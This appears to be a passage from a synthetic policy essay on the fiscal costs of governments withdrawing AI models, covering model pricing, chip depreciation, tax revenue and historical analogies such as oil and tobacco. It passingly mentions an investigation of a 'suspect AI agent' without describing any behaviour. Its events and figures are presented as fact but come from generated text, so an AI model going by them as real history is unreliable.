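Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, and the older Opus models cost $25. When a customer switched to an older model and bought the same amount of output, Anthropic kept half of that customer's spending instead of losing all of it. If Anthropic's costs also fell by half, so would its taxable profit from that customer.

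The same ease of switching can make a withdrawal less useful. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software flaws that had alarmed the government. The company had an interest in that argument, but if it was right, attackers could have switched models as easily as everyone else. Withdrawing a model works well when no other model has the same fault, but investigators don't know whether that is true in the case of the suspect AI agent.

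### Competition and falling prices

Competition may shrink the rent from AI before governments come to depend on it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes an AI consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's models in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some free models were as good.

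AI companies' share prices depend heavily on their gross margins, the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation assumed a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent, and the margin was then about 44 percent. PitchBook thought the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less if the margin fell below 35 percent. A price war could therefore eliminate most of the capital gains that California expects to tax, even if people used AI more than ever.

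So far, developers have kept their pricing power on the newest models. Anthropic doubled its top price in June 2026, although token prices have generally been falling fast. Customers seem willing to pay a premium for the best model but very little for last year's models.

If rents shrink early, governments will have little to protect and withdrawal will be easier. If they shrink after a government has built its budget around them, it will face a loss like Chile's when synthetic nitrate arrived, and it may cling to whatever AI income is left.

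### Taxes that already work

Most governments that collect AI revenue today already have an income tax, whereas Saudi Arabia had dismantled its income tax before it needed one. US individual and payroll taxes raise roughly $4.2 trillion a year, so Congress would have to raise those receipts by only about 0.6 percent to replace $25 billion of AI revenue. Having these taxes in place makes it easier to give up AI revenue, which is a large advantage over most oil states.

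California benefits less because it collects most of its AI revenue through the income tax. A slump in technology shares would reduce receipts from the same tax the state would need to raise.

### Idle chips and lost customers

When the Hormuz blockade stopped most of Iraq's exports, the unpumped oil stayed in the ground, and Iraq could still sell it later. A data center that shuts down for a year cannot sell that year's computing afterward, and its chips are a year older when it restarts.

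*AI Chip Lifespans*, a CITP Blog post by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, explains why AI chips lose value with age. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and each does more work per watt. A data center with a fixed supply of electricity can therefore earn more by replacing its old chips, which eventually earn less than they cost to power and cool. The price of renting an H100, one of Nvidia's most widely used AI chips, fell from more than $8 an hour at its peak to $2.10 in December 2025.

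An H100 earned its owner $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, according to Fortune (2026). On these figures, an owner who had to leave the chip idle for its whole second year could not make up that income by running it a year longer at the end.

Other evidence suggests that chips last longer than this. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 20 percent since January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, the generation before the H100, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke. Companies also assume different server lives in their accounts. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while the data-center company CoreWeave kept six, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU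 Shortage* describes a shortage of computing during which rental prices rose, so the rise is weak evidence that old chips hold their value in ordinary times.

Suppose a country's data centers hold $500 billion worth of chips that lose their value evenly over three years. A one-year halt would waste about $167 billion of that value, and a two-week halt about $6.4 billion. If the chips last six years, both figures halve. The chips' aging is therefore a strong argument only against a long halt. Aging also matters little when a government withdraws a single model, because the owner can run something else on the same chips.

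A company could also lose its lead because of a pause. Oil buyers who found other suppliers during the blockade could return to Iraq, since one cargo of crude can usually replace another. A bank that has rebuilt its software around a rival's AI has less reason to switch back. During the June suspension, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that foreign customers would move to models from their own countries. FutureSearch expected little lasting damage, and the suspension, which lasted less than three weeks, was probably too short for many customers to leave.

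### AI as an input to business and government

Oil exporters sell most of their oil abroad, and few other businesses needed opium or vodka to operate. AI is an input to much domestic production, so withdrawing it also reduces tax revenue from the firms that use it.

For example, suppose a chain of clinics pays $10 million a year for an AI system that saves it $30 million, and the AI company makes a $3 million profit on the sale. At a 25 percent tax rate, the treasury collects $750,000 from the AI company and $5 million on the clinics' extra $20 million of profit. If the clinics lost the system, the treasury would lose $5.75 million, but a finance ministry that tracked only AI companies' taxes would expect to lose $750,000. Most of the extra loss reflects real harm to the clinics, so it is a legitimate reason for caution.

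Governments also use AI themselves. FedScoop reported in 2026 that millions of US federal employees had used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude under government-wide deals. That February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but PBS reported that the Pentagon got six months to remove technology embedded in military platforms. Six months would have been far too long if the reason had been a dangerous fault instead of a political dispute.

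AI companies also depend on their own models. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Withdrawing a model inside the company could therefore deprive engineers of a tool they would use to find the fault. The June order had a similar drawback because it locked out Anthropic's foreign employees along with its customers.

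### Revenue that does not run out

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments have less reason to build up other industries if their main revenue never runs out. South Korea's plan to put some of its chip windfall into AI projects fits their concern.

Governments also diversify because prices swing, and the chip slump of 2022–24 would be reason enough for a sensible finance ministry to do so. AI revenue has no final date, which probably makes it a little harder for governments to reduce their dependence on it, because each one can leave building up other revenue to the next.

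### Companies and computing that can move

Unlike an oil field, an AI company can move some of its business abroad. In Wossnig's model, a government can tax the workers, robots and data centers on its territory, but the owner can hold the AI software and the rights to it elsewhere. The model also assumes that each percentage point of wealth tax moves about 2 percent of households' shareholdings abroad, a figure based on research into how often the very rich leave. If that is a fair guide, most of the investors and engineers whose gains California taxes would stay through a temporary suspension. Profits and computing contracts could move faster.

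Mobility can make a government more or less willing to curb a company's AI systems. Officials may delay if they fear the company will leave. But a company that can shift its profits abroad also pays less tax at home, so officials have less revenue to protect. Critics of taxes on American AI companies say the taxes would in effect subsidize foreign models, and they could make the same objection to a withdrawal.

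Most of the rent also goes to a few countries. In Wossnig's most extreme case, the rent approaches half of the economy's output, and foreigners end up owning almost all the capital in a country that imports its AI. A worldwide withdrawal would need only a few governments to agree, which should make it easier to arrange, but those governments would lose the most money.

### AI in the tax office

Tax offices can use AI to spot false returns and choose whom to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service said in 2023 that it was using AI to select large partnerships for audits. If such tools raised more money from existing taxes, a government could replace lost AI revenue more easily.

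The benefit could disappear in an emergency if the tax office depended on the withdrawn system. FedScoop reported that the Treasury Department, which includes the Internal Revenue Service, was among the agencies that dropped or planned to drop Anthropic's tools after Trump's order. A tax office would lose little if it could switch to another company's model, but it might struggle to collect even ordinary taxes if it had dismissed its human auditors.

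### One model, one company or all advanced AI

The withdrawal formula can show how much the scale of a withdrawal matters. In the main example, stopping all AI costs the treasury $25 billion a year and the economy $20 billion, and the government can replace 40 percent of the lost revenue. Suppose one company has a third of the market and its rivals would pick up three quarters of its sales. Its newest model brings in a fifth of its revenue, and the company would keep half of that as customers moved to its older models. For simplicity, the loss to the economy shrinks in proportion to the loss to the treasury. Officials add the budget gap to the cost of withdrawal (λ = 1), and withdrawal prevents a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion.

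| What the government withdraws | Lost tax revenue | Unfilled gap | Chance of disaster needed for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.12 percent |
| One company's systems | $2.1 billion | $1.3 billion | 0.29 percent |
| All advanced AI | $25 billion | $15 billion | 3.5 percent |

The first two thresholds are low only if the danger is specific to the withdrawn systems. If rival models had the same fault and withdrawing one model prevented only a tenth of the damage, the threshold for withdrawing it would rise to about 1.2 percent.

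Trump's order against Anthropic is the best available evidence of what happens when one company's AI systems are withdrawn, although it applied only to the government's own use. Several departments switched to competitors within days. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an outdated OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*. Employees may have had a worse chatbot, but OpenAI presumably gained business that Anthropic lost, and the tax base moved with that business.

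A federal judge paused the order on March 26, and the agency that manages government purchasing restored Anthropic's tools, according to GSA (2026). In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, but a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a security risk, Nolan reported. If a government withdrew a company's systems on weak evidence, the company would have a strong incentive to sue, and the government might have to restore them within a month.

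Share prices can spread the damage beyond one model or company. After the June suspension, FutureSearch left its median forecast of Anthropic's market value at about $1.1 trillion but cut its pessimistic forecast from $750 billion to $627 billion. It reversed most of that cut when the order ended. Suppose a permanent ban halved the value of a $1 trillion company, and Californians owned a tenth of its shares and would otherwise have sold a fifth of their holdings that year. Their taxable gains would fall by up to $10 billion, and the state would lose about $1.3 billion, or half a percent of its General Fund. A fall in technology shares generally would cost the state far more.

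A halt to all advanced AI would leave customers with no equally capable alternative. *The Big AI State*, Chen's policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, cites Jason Furman's calculation that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1 percent a year without investment in data centers and information technology. That figure exaggerates how much a halt would reduce growth, because much of the equipment was imported. Furman's later estimate of the investment's contribution to growth, which accounts for imports, is far lower.

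Chen notes that lenders have accepted AI chips as collateral. A halt would therefore reduce both the income borrowers need to repay their loans and the value of the collateral. A government might then have to rescue banks while its own revenue was falling. Chip-exporting countries would lose revenue too.

Governments could reduce the damage by withdrawing only the newest systems. If every company had to go back to models from two years earlier, the chips would keep running, and clinics and banks would keep some of the benefit. Customers would probably pay much less for older models, so AI companies' profits and the taxes on them would still fall sharply. Investigators would also need to know that the older models were safe.

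### Which historical comparisons still hold

China's campaign against its internet companies is a good guide to what would happen if one company's AI systems were withdrawn. Customers had rivals to turn to, and the campaign's effect on Alibaba hardly touched the government's wider tax base. China's caps on property developers' debt are closer to a halt to all advanced AI, because the effects of falling land sales spread to buyers, banks and local budgets.

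The tobacco bond case of 2003 also still applies to AI revenue. If Philip Morris had gone bankrupt, most smokers would have bought other brands, many of whose makers also paid the states under the settlement. The payment due that April might have been late, but much of the long-term revenue would have continued. When an AI company warns that a suspension would destroy it and the taxes it pays, governments should ask whether its customers would switch to other companies they also tax.

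Defenders of India's opium exports argued that Chinese farmers would replace any supply India withheld. That argument is stronger for AI, because rival models are already on sale and a customer can switch in days. It is weaker when the danger comes from a fault in one company's system, because customers who switch avoid that danger.

The oil phase-outs are a less useful comparison. Denmark can leave its remaining gas in the ground and still decide to extract it in 2040, whereas an AI company that stops for several years may have little left to restart. AI companies and their investors would therefore have more reason than oil companies to fight a long halt. Iraq's experience in 2026 is a fair guide to the first months without AI revenue but too optimistic a guide to the recovery. Iraq's exports were back to their prewar volume by October, while a data center that had stood idle for years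 would need new chips and new customers.

The Saudi and Alaskan histories of neglected taxes have little bearing on South Korea or the United States today, because both countries still collect most of their revenue from broad taxes. Those histories would become more relevant if job losses or tax cuts eroded that revenue.
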